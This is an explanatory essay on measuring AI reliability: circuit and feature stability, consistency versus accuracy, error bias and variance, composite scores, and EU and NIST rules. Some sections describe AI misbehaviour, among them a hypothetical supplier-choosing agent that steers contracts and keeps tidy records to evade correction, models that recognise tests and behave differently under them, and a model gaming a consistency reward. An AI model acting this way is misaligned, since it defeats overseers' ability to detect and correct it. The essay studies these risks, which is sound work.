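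Even so, random noise is a poor explanation for the orderly families in Sun's addition results. Suppose a model uses one mechanism for four subtasks, A, B, C and D. By the attenuation formula, the similarity between any two then depends only on the reliabilities of their measurements. The A–B similarity times the C–D similarity therefore equals the A–C similarity times the B–D similarity, because both products contain the same four reliabilities. If the A–B and C–D similarities were both 0.7 and the A–C and B–D similarities were both 0.5, the products would be 0.49 and 0.25, a gap that random noise could produce only by chance.

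Sun didn't run this test, but the families follow the same pattern, with high similarity within each family and lower similarity between families. There is also no reason to expect noise to group sums by the lengths of their numbers.

Systematic errors in the approximation might still create families, because sums with the same number of digits have the same layout and could produce similar errors. The families therefore probably reflect a real difference in how the model processes the sums or in how the method responds to their layout, but nobody can tell how large that difference is without a baseline.

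### Features that depend on a random seed

Some researchers build circuits from "features" instead of attention heads and MLPs. They often find these by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity using a few features at a time from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as percentage signs. But the autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, which adds another source of variation.

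Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the small model Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared between autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

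The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. An older autoencoder design was also more stable than a newer one. Many of the unshared features still looked meaningful, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at this in more detail in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the model, dictionary size and matching rule differed.

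The unstable features also mattered less. Removing a set of stable features damaged both the reconstruction of GPT-2's activity and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

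Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of the model's internal space in every run. In the same way, two surveyors could map one field with grids at different angles, and none of their lines would match. This is a form of non-identifiability, and more data wouldn't show which set of features is right. An evaluator could instead compare the regions the model uses in two cases, which should be more repeatable than comparing individual features.

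Researchers can also make the dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and built new autoencoders from them. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activity about as well as ordinary ones. Other teams have tried tying features more closely to the data, combining several autoencoders, and training on text the model wrote.

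### Reporting stability as a number

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that researchers report stability alongside other qualities, such as whether a circuit causes the behaviour. It proposes three formulas. *Cross-seed agreement* is the average similarity between the results of every pair of runs with different seeds. *Hyperparameter sensitivity* is the gap between the highest and lowest results across the analyst's settings, divided by the average result. *Paraphrase consistency* measures how steady a component's effect is when the prompt is reworded. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the effect's variance to the average of its square.

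For a single prompt and its paraphrases, the last formula equals 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. An effect scores 0.8 if its standard deviation is half its mean, and 0.5 if the two are equal. If edges varied as much across paraphrases as they did across prompts in the GPT-2 experiment, exact measurements would typically score about 0.8 and approximate ones would often score below 0.5. Paraphrases should cause less variation than entirely different prompts, so real scores may well be higher.

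Measured as the gap between the highest and lowest results, hyperparameter sensitivity tends to increase as researchers try more settings, so a thorough researcher may report a worse figure than a careless one. For a fair comparison, both would have to test the same settings.

Barez and colleagues don't propose a pass mark for stability. They acknowledge that other formulas may suit some purposes better, that any threshold would need testing, and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

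### Cost and model size

Measuring every edge exactly takes two runs of the model for each edge and prompt. For GPT-2's 32,491 edges and 100 prompts, that is about 6.5 million runs. Sun's graph of Llama-3.1-8B has more than 1.5 million edges, so the same procedure would take over 300 million runs of a much larger model. Gradient approximations need only a handful of passes per prompt, however many edges there are, so researchers accept the extra noise. Sun's experiments ran on two high-end graphics processors.

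A repeat-measurement baseline need not take much more compute. When a circuit's scores are averages over prompts, an evaluator can save the scores for each prompt and resample them without running the model again. Comparing sparse autoencoders across seeds takes more compute, because each seed requires a new training run.

Model size may also affect repeatability. On the sentences about names, the average overlap under resampling was 0.67 for GPT-2, 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 for its instruction-trained version. Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. But GPT-2 and the Llama models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

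Models of similar size can have very different graphs. Gemma-2-9B has about 720,000 edges in Sun's analysis, roughly half as many as the slightly smaller Llama-3.1-8B. If most of the extra edges do very little, noise can shuffle their ranks and lower Llama's stability score, even if the two models reason equally consistently. Ranking models on raw scores could therefore penalise those that are harder to measure. An evaluator could correct each score by dividing it by the model's own baseline, but a low baseline would magnify any error and make the corrected score unreliable.

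Long answers are also hard to measure because most methods find the circuit behind a single token. Sun extended the measurement to answers of several tokens by adding up an edge's effect on each one, assuming the model had produced all the earlier tokens correctly. This works for an arithmetic problem with one right answer, but less well for an essay or a long program, which can be correct in many ways. Barez and colleagues describe behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an unsolved problem for circuit analysis.

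### Who can repeat the measurement?

To replace a signal inside a model, a researcher needs the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download the weights of the Gemma and Llama models in these studies, and other researchers have published feature dictionaries for both families. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, but outsiders can't repeat that work because the model's weights aren't public.

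Only the developer of a closed model, and anyone it gives access to the model's internals, can calculate a circuit score or check how much the score varies between measurements. By contrast, a customer who doubts the model's published accuracy can check it by sending the model the test questions and marking the answers.

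## Can a model be coherent and still wrong?

A model can be coherent and wrong, because coherence depends only on whether its answers are consistent with each other, and false answers can be perfectly consistent. Customers of a closed model can often check coherence without an answer key or access to the model's internals, so they may be tempted to treat a good result as a sign of accuracy.

### Reading an eye chart

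*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four commercial models on an eye chart for people who can't read the alphabet. The chart has 61 copies of the letter E, each pointing left, right, up or down. On four versions of the chart, every E points the same way, so a consistent model should give one direction for the whole chart. In its default mode, Gemini did this in 96% of readings, but only 43% of its answers across the charts were right. GPT did it every time and was 97% accurate.

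Gemini, the least accurate of the four models in that mode, also had the lowest consistency, at 96%. But the gap in consistency was four points, compared with 54 points for accuracy, and Gemini would have met almost any pass mark for consistency. The 61 matching answers are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model may judge the chart once and repeat the result.

Claude's default mode is a clearer case. It read every E on the "up" chart as pointing down, and gave the same answer under two different prompts and to different testers. Repeat consistency and variant consistency were both perfect on that chart, but accuracy was zero. A check across related cases could still have caught the error. Claude also answered "down" for the chart whose Es pointed down, so an evaluator who turned the image upside down and asked again would have got the same answer twice and known that one was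 wrong.

### Agreeing with its own mistakes

Developers often have a model check its own work, for instance by asking a coding agent to review a change it has just written. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how well ten models agreed with themselves when checking their own work. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. They scaled the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

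They then looked at how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimated that a consistency score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This pattern holds between models, but within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the result. For example, some may be more inclined to say yes, and a model that approves whatever it reads will usually agree with its own output. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. The pattern also became much weaker when they left out one of the 12 tests, which concerned answers with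 incomplete explanations. Their results are a good reason not to choose a medical model by its self-agreement, but they are weak evidence that making a given model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

### Equal treatment from a poor judge

A model can also be consistent because it ignores the question. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, gave invented résumés to eight chat services and changed only the names, which signalled the candidate's race and gender. On the two stronger résumés, Grok's default version gave all six groups the same average score as the same résumé with no name. On the weakest résumé, named candidates scored up to about five points lower than the version with no name.

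Webster then had the models score the résumés for jobs they didn't match. For a human-resources post, Grok gave the human-resources manager 92, a call-centre manager 92, and a finance manager 89, while ChatGPT's default version gave them 83, 61 and 24. Across all the pairings, the match between résumé and job explained none of the variation in Grok's scores. Much of Grok's apparent fairness probably came from giving nearly everyone a high score.

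Grok did very well on one common measure of stability, because its scores for an identical résumé hardly varied. But its intraclass correlation, another common measure, was only 0.08, where 1 is perfect. Intraclass correlation compares the differences between candidates with the differences between runs, so a judge who barely distinguishes between candidates scores poorly however steady the marks are. To detect this problem, an evaluator should prefer a measure that includes real differences between cases.

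### Wrong answers that survive repetition

Asking a model the same question several times reveals errors that appear in only some of its answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their consistent errors stayed as common or became more common. All four types of error-detection method in the study worked poorly on consistent errors. If this pattern continues, repeated sampling will reveal a shrinking share of errors as models get larger.

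*MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark of mortgage-lending tasks, has two versions of each question, each with its own set of documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after a wrong answer on the first as after a right one. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral. The study attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs rather than chance.

The ratio alone can't establish that, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of error on a tenth of the questions and a 1% chance on the rest, with every error an independent slip. The ratio would be about 12, higher than Gemini's, even though the model has no stable false belief. An evaluator would also have to check whether the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

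Instability is still a useful warning. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) reworded maths questions in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. This disagreement correlated at about 0.5 with the share of other models that got the original question wrong, but at only about 0.2 among questions the model itself had got wrong.

One of their examples also shows that the choice of comparison matters. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to find (x + 2)² given that √(x + 2) = 2. It got the original question wrong but all seven rewordings right. Its consistency score was still perfect, because the score compares the answers to the rewordings only with each other, not with the original answer.

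### When is agreement evidence of truth?

Suppose three people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 2.7%. So when all three agree, the chance that they are right is 34.3/(34.3 + 2.7), or about 93%.

If two of them copied the first, they were bound to agree, and the probability stays at 70%. Even a 50% chance that they copied removes most of the benefit of their agreement, leaving the probability at only about 76%.

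Repeated runs of a model can resemble either case. Suppose the tasks for Systems A and B in the earlier example were yes-or-no questions. System B has an 80% chance of being right on each run, so when three of its answers match, they are right about 98% of the time. System A fails the same 20 tasks every time, so its three matching answers are right 80% of the time, no more often than a single answer. Someone who sees only three matching answers to one question can't tell which system produced them.

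Philosophers have debated a similar problem about coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified if they fit together well. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has strong evidence against a suspect, but a credible witness saw the suspect far away at the time of the crime. The detective can remove the conflict by supposing that the witness saw the suspect's identical twin. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but they include an extra claim that might be false, so they are less likely to all be true than before.

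A defender of coherence can reply that longer stories are always at this disadvantage, and that agreement between separate sources is what matters. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann examined such agreement in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), as did Erik Olsson in *Against Coherence* (2005). Agreement supports a claim if each source is at least somewhat reliable and the sources are at least partly independent. But they proved that even under these favourable conditions, no general measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

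A model's answers all come from one network and one body of training data, so they are far from independent. Asking several models may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, three forecasts with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, so consulting all three adds little. The correlation doesn't prove that the models share a bias, since even two ideal forecasters would both be wrong whenever something unlikely happened.

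Agreement between models tracked accuracy much better on the eye charts. Wasif and colleagues took the most common answer for each letter across all the models, modes and testers, and measured how often each model agreed with it in each mode. That agreement rate had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. The correlation is slightly inflated because each model helped to form the consensus, and it comes from only eight combinations of model and mode. The consensus was usually correct because the models tended to make different mistakes. Claude's errors were mostly "down" and Gemini's mostly "right", so the wrong answers were split and the correct one usually came first. If all the models had made the same mistakes, the consensus would have been wrong too.

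### Systematic and scattered errors

Statisticians call these two kinds of error bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 13 every time. Its average answer is off by 3, which is its bias, and its answers don't vary, so its average squared error is 3², or 9. Another model answers 7, 10 and 13 equally often. Its average answer is exactly right, but its answers have a variance of 6, so its average squared error is also 6. In general, average squared error equals bias squared plus variance. Averaging many answers reduces variance but not bias, so it would help only the second model.

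*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this split to study how capable models fail. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would make systematic errors, while a "hot mess" would make scattered ones, with results more like industrial accidents. The paper's example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

They define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the model that always answers 13, and 1 for the other model. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split based on probabilities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question.

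The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more scattered their errors became. Models reason longer on hard questions, so the team also compared different answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning than usual were more scattered but about as accurate.

On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, which fits the finding that inconsistent errors shrink with size while consistent ones persist. On the hardest questions, the inconsistent share of errors stayed level or rose with size, though the team describes that trend as noisy.

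They also averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to science questions. Doubling the number of answers roughly halved the variance and left the bias unchanged. Agents often can't reduce variance this way, because actions such as sending an email or deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

### Does the study measure coherence?

Error-incoherence is a share of a model's errors, so it doesn't depend on how many errors there are. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that the score on a single multiple-choice question is roughly the chance of giving any answer except the model's most common one, divided by the chance of giving a wrong answer. If the most common answer is right, the two chances are equal and the score is 1. A model that is wrong once in 30 attempts therefore gets the same score on that question as one that is right 12 times and splits the other 18 evenly between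 two wrong answers.

Hägele and colleagues add up variance and error over all the questions before dividing, so a question the model rarely gets wrong counts for little. Even so, a high error-incoherence score doesn't mean that a model is erratic in the everyday sense. Suppose a model answers 99 questions correctly 29 times out of 30 and always gives the same wrong answer to one more. It is about 96% accurate, yet its error-incoherence is about 0.77.

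*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by RobertM, objects to the paper's use of the word "coherent". Under the paper's measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as highly coherent, and an excellent model counts as incoherent if its few errors are random. RobertM also argues that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the study's authors conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team later revised its blog post to clarify that the measure covers only the make-up of a model's errors.

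The result on reasoning length may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and tell us little about the models. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't rule this out.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries about a model that drifts steadily away from the truth while its outputs still look consistent. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, and so has an interest in the argument. Where there is an answer key, the drift would appear as bias, and the split would catch it. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, where people most want a substitute for accuracy, because there is no answer key and bias can't be calculated.

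### Bad aims pursued consistently

Suppose a company tests two AI agents for choosing suppliers. The first occasionally picks a bad supplier at random. The second steers every contract it can to one overpriced supplier and writes justifications for the choice. Both may waste the same amount of money in the first month, but the company can often catch the first agent's mistakes by running it again and getting a different answer, whereas the second agent will make the same choice again. The second agent's choices also build on each other, and it could even learn that keeping tidy records helps it avoid correction.

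A coherent system with bad aims may be worse than an erratic one. In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an author of the "Hot Mess" study argues that if nearly all of a model's error is variance, any unwanted goal it pursues is unlikely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. The author considers that a much better situation.

An incoherent model can also be more dangerous than a consistently wrong one, because a single random action can do irreversible damage and nobody can plan for it. A consistent fault is easier to predict and work around once someone has found it, as with System A. Coherence makes bad aims more dangerous mainly when the system has enough power to act on them and its overseers can't easily see what it is doing.

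### Training a model to be consistent

Training a model directly for consistency can remove real faults. In 2024, James Chua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions with a misleading hint, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and trained it to reason as it had without the hint. Training against one kind of hint reduced biased reasoning of that kind by 86% on new tasks, and reduced other kinds by an average of 37%. The method needs no answer key because the training target is the model's own response to the question without the hint.

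Training for consistency without an answer key can also reinforce errors. If the model answers the plain question wrongly, it learns to repeat that answer under more conditions. Training a model towards its most common answer likewise helps on questions it usually gets right but reinforces errors on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose three answers to a yes-or-no question are independent and each is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 0.78 when p is 0.7 but only 0.35 when p is 0.4.

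A model can also raise its coherence score without answering any better, most simply by giving the same answer every time. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found in 2025 that a model rewarded for matching its own majority answer improved at first, but its performance eventually collapsed as it learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. Less extreme rules can have a similar effect. For example, some models became more consistent about risk by calculating expected value and ignoring the scenario.

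Developers can make this harder by pairing each change that shouldn't matter with one that should. A résumé screener would have to give the same score when only the name changes and a much lower one when the experience doesn't suit the job. Grok's default version would have passed most of the first test and failed the second. A model could still learn a rule that fits only those two sets of examples, so the developer would also need to test it on kinds of change that weren't in its training.

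### Coherent only when tested

A model may also behave more consistently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish evaluations from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the researchers' human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to change its behaviour, but doesn't mean that it will.

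Models may recognise coherence tests especially easily, because few ordinary users ask whether an event will happen and then whether it won't, or offer 11 versions of the same gamble. Even a single question asked in its own session may look artificial enough to reveal that it is a test. If a model then answers more carefully, its score will describe only its behaviour under test.

The same problem limits what splitting error into bias and variance can reveal about deliberate deception. RobertM complains that the Hot Mess study basically assumes away models that hide their aims. The author replies that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true of failures in real use, but if the model recognises the test and answers correctly, its measured bias will be close to zero.

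An evaluator could look for this by changing details that shouldn't matter in real requests, used with permission. If answers to these vary much more than answers to the formal test, the test score is a poor guide to everyday use. Test awareness isn't the only possible cause, though. With the more detailed of the two eye-chart prompts, Claude read the "up" chart perfectly through the developer API but got every letter wrong in the consumer app's default mode. Wasif and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was image processing, hidden instructions or another difference between the API and the app.

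## Could these measures replace average accuracy in reports and rules?

Measures of consistency and coherence can't safely replace average accuracy, because a model can do well on them while getting most answers wrong. They can supplement it in reports, and regulators or buyers can use some of them to set minimum standards. For both uses, it is hard to combine many scores into a few without losing important information. A consistency score is usually an average over tasks, so it can hide weak spots, as average accuracy can.

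An overall consistency score can hide which tasks an agent handles unreliably. Suppose two agents each have an outcome consistency of 0.90 over 100 tasks. The first succeeds about 97% of the time on every task. The second always gets the same result on each of 90 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other ten. If those ten involve refunds, an airline needs to know that before it lets the second agent issue them.

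### Averages that penalise weak spots

An evaluator can combine scores so that the weak ones count for more. Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on four kinds of task. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 0.70. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is 0.52. The harmonic mean, which is 4 divided by the sum of 1/score, is 0.30. All three belong to a family called power means:

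M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p),

where s stands for each score in turn. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, here 0.1.

The choice of p can reverse a ranking. A second model that scores 0.6 on all four kinds of task has a mean of 0.60 whatever p is, so it ranks below the first model on the arithmetic mean and above it on the other two. Which model is better depends on how it is used. If users can take the fourth kind of task elsewhere, the first model is better. But if every job needs one task of each kind, and the scores are success rates with independent successes, the first model completes about 7% of jobs and the second about 13%.

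Stricter means are also more sensitive to measurement error. If the weak score could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the arithmetic mean could be between 0.69 and 0.71, but the harmonic mean could be between 0.17 and 0.40.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied power means to profiles of ability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory, and taken the arithmetic mean. Fourati recombined the same scores:

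| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The last row is Fourati's proposed measure. GPT-5 does badly on it mainly because it scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Fourati also imagined a successor that scored 30% on that ability and was otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%, compared with 16% for GPT-5.

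A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's final score of 24% depends partly on this arbitrary choice. If the number were ten thousand times larger, which would still represent an ability of 1% at most, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 40% instead of 16%.

Fourati defends the lower figures by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of unfamiliar reasoning problems. I don't find this persuasive, because the percentage on any test depends on how hard its designers made it, and easier problems would have produced scores closer to 58%.

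Fourati uses "coherence" to mean balance between abilities, not consistency across cases. A model that scored 60% on every ability would get 60% on Fourati's measure even if it contradicted itself constantly.

### Whether a profile lasts

Both the original AGI score and Fourati's version rely on one round of testing. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, in which case the first score measured something temporary. Reynolds compares intelligence to a biological species, whose members share features because mechanisms such as reproduction keep those features together. An evaluator should therefore test whether a model's abilities stay together when conditions change.

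Reynolds proposes three measures, together called the Cluster Stability Index. *Profile stability* measures whether a model keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when the evaluator adds a delay, removes outside tools or changes the type of problem. *Durable learning* measures whether it retains what it was taught across sessions without outside help. *Error decay* measures whether it makes fewer mistakes when it has repeated chances to correct itself.

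To calculate profile stability, the evaluator correlates the ten original scores with the ten scores under each changed condition, averages the correlations, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation compares only the shape of two profiles, so profile stability would still be perfect if every score fell by half. If the strengths and weaknesses were reshuffled at random, it would be about 0.5. Profile stability would therefore make sense only alongside the scores themselves.

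Reynolds also argues against giving all ten abilities equal weight, because a system that stores nothing can't build on experience, while a slow one can still learn. Yet the paper's illustrative weights give long-term storage 7%, down from 10% under equal weighting, so a model with no long-term storage would lose fewer points. The weights come largely from research on people, and Reynolds describes them as a starting point.

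The paper proposes the Cluster Stability Index, offers predictions for others to test, and uses an imaginary model profile as its example. It therefore provides no evidence yet that a stable profile predicts how well a model will do in use.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They also measure safety, but leave it out of the average because the harm that matters most is rare.

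Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity, where the most severe kind counts as 1, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that does severe damage in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99. If its other three scores averaged 0.80, including safety as a fourth would raise its overall score to about 0.85. The researchers instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a decline in it.

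The safety score can also hide a rare disaster. A minor violation counts as 0.25, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and an agent that causes a rare disaster can get the same score. To tell them apart, a buyer needs to see the frequency and severity of violations separately, and the team reports both.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act already sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and consistency in high-risk AI systems, including some used in courts and education (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must give these systems an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the systems must perform consistently in both respects throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

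Article 15 sets no numerical minimum and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Its consistency requirement is mainly about steady performance over time, so a system that contradicted itself equally often every month might meet it. The separate wording on inconsistencies could still apply to those contradictions.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that these requirements fit AI agents poorly. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for what counts as correct, and many agents do work that has none. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is clearly the right one. The Act doesn't define consistency, which in practice usually means how much accuracy or robustness varies over time. If accuracy is meaningless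 for a task, measuring how much it varies is meaningless too.

Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents best because it concerns behaviour under changing conditions. But the Act mostly treats it as resistance to technical faults, through measures such as backup systems. Agents can also fail without a technical fault, in ways a backup system wouldn't prevent. When Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, an improved version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

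Their criticism of accuracy is strong, but Article 15 leaves developers some room to respond because it doesn't specify which metrics they must use. A developer could test the housing agent on paired applications, as in the résumé example. Some pairs would differ only in the applicant's name and others only in the urgency of the need, though someone would still have to decide which differences matter.

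Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in July 2026 delayed it because, according to the Council of the EU (2026), the necessary standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready in time. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in education, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The amending law did not change the wording of Article 15, but it allows the Commission to limit the article's requirements for some regulated products if other laws protect people at least as well.

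### What Princeton told NIST

In the United States, NIST has been drafting voluntary guidance on benchmark testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments on a first public draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft focuses on model capabilities, but according to NIST, many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team behind the agent reliability study, urges NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right. The draft treats the number of attempts at each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The team wants NIST to require repeated attempts, along with tests that vary the wording, the data formats and the faults an agent encounters. Reports would score consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately,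 alongside accuracy, and would include the worst outcomes as well as the average.

The comment also sensibly recommends that developers qualify their claims according to whether a person will check the agent's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful to someone who reviews everything it does but unfit to act alone.

However, Princeton University's claim that the four dimensions are independent of capability is too strong, because an agent's accuracy limits how low its outcome consistency can be. An agent that is right on only 10% of tasks would automatically pass a rule that required an outcome consistency of at least 0.60. A rule that requires consistency therefore needs to require accuracy too.

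Evaluators will find little settled official guidance on agent reliability. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of its draft. The NIST office responsible is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance on automated testing that does not cover agents. For questions such as agent reliability, it refers readers to the NIST draft and to research documents, including the work of Rabanser and colleagues.

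### Replace accuracy, add a profile or set minimums?

Suppose an airline is choosing between three hypothetical agents to handle refund requests:

| Agent | Average accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| X | 92% | 0.75 |
| Y | 88% | 0.95 |
| Z | 20% | 0.97 |

If the airline replaced accuracy with consistency, it would choose Z, which is consistent but mishandles most requests. If it considered both measures, it would reject Z and have to decide whether Y's consistency is worth losing four points of accuracy. If it required at least 85% accuracy and a consistency of at least 0.90, only Y would pass.

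The best candidate to replace average accuracy is pass^k, the share of tasks an agent would get right k times in a row, because an agent can't score well on it by failing consistently. But pass^k is a stricter form of accuracy and needs the same marked answers. The result also depends on k, so figures from developers who chose different values wouldn't be comparable.

Average accuracy is easier to measure than the alternatives, since an evaluator can run each task once and count the right answers. By contrast, the Princeton team's comment describes more than 500 runs for 14 models on two benchmarks, an average of about 18 runs per model on each benchmark. Measuring internal mechanisms takes more resources still and requires access that most customers don't have. According to a summary of the NIST draft in ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, buyers use benchmarks when time and resources are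 short, and benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers.

Accuracy is also easy to compare across models, because scores on the same test under the same conditions have the same meaning. It is also tied to outcomes. A traveller who is owed a refund cares whether the agent pays it, and cares little whether the agent would have followed the same steps on another day. The link to outcomes is weaker if the test tasks don't resemble the real ones, or if some mistakes do far more harm than others, but most measures of consistency share those weaknesses.

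Average accuracy can also be measured better instead of being replaced. In the February report that distinguished accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions, NIST applied a more detailed statistical model to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this method estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. That helps a buyer judge whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference, but it can't reveal a shortcut that works on every test question.

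Reporting a profile of measures alongside accuracy keeps these advantages and adds information for buyers with different needs. An airline could give most weight to severe errors, while a novelist might not mind if a writing assistant behaved differently every time. However, a profile often yields no overall winner, and a developer with a dozen measures can advertise the most flattering one. Reporting a fixed list of measures would limit this selective advertising. Reporting results for each type of task would also limit it, and would reveal weak spots such as refunds for the second agent.

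Thresholds suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to let an agent act without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to real use, much as aircraft systems need certification. With a separate minimum for each measure, a strength in one can't make up for a failure in another, as it can in an average.

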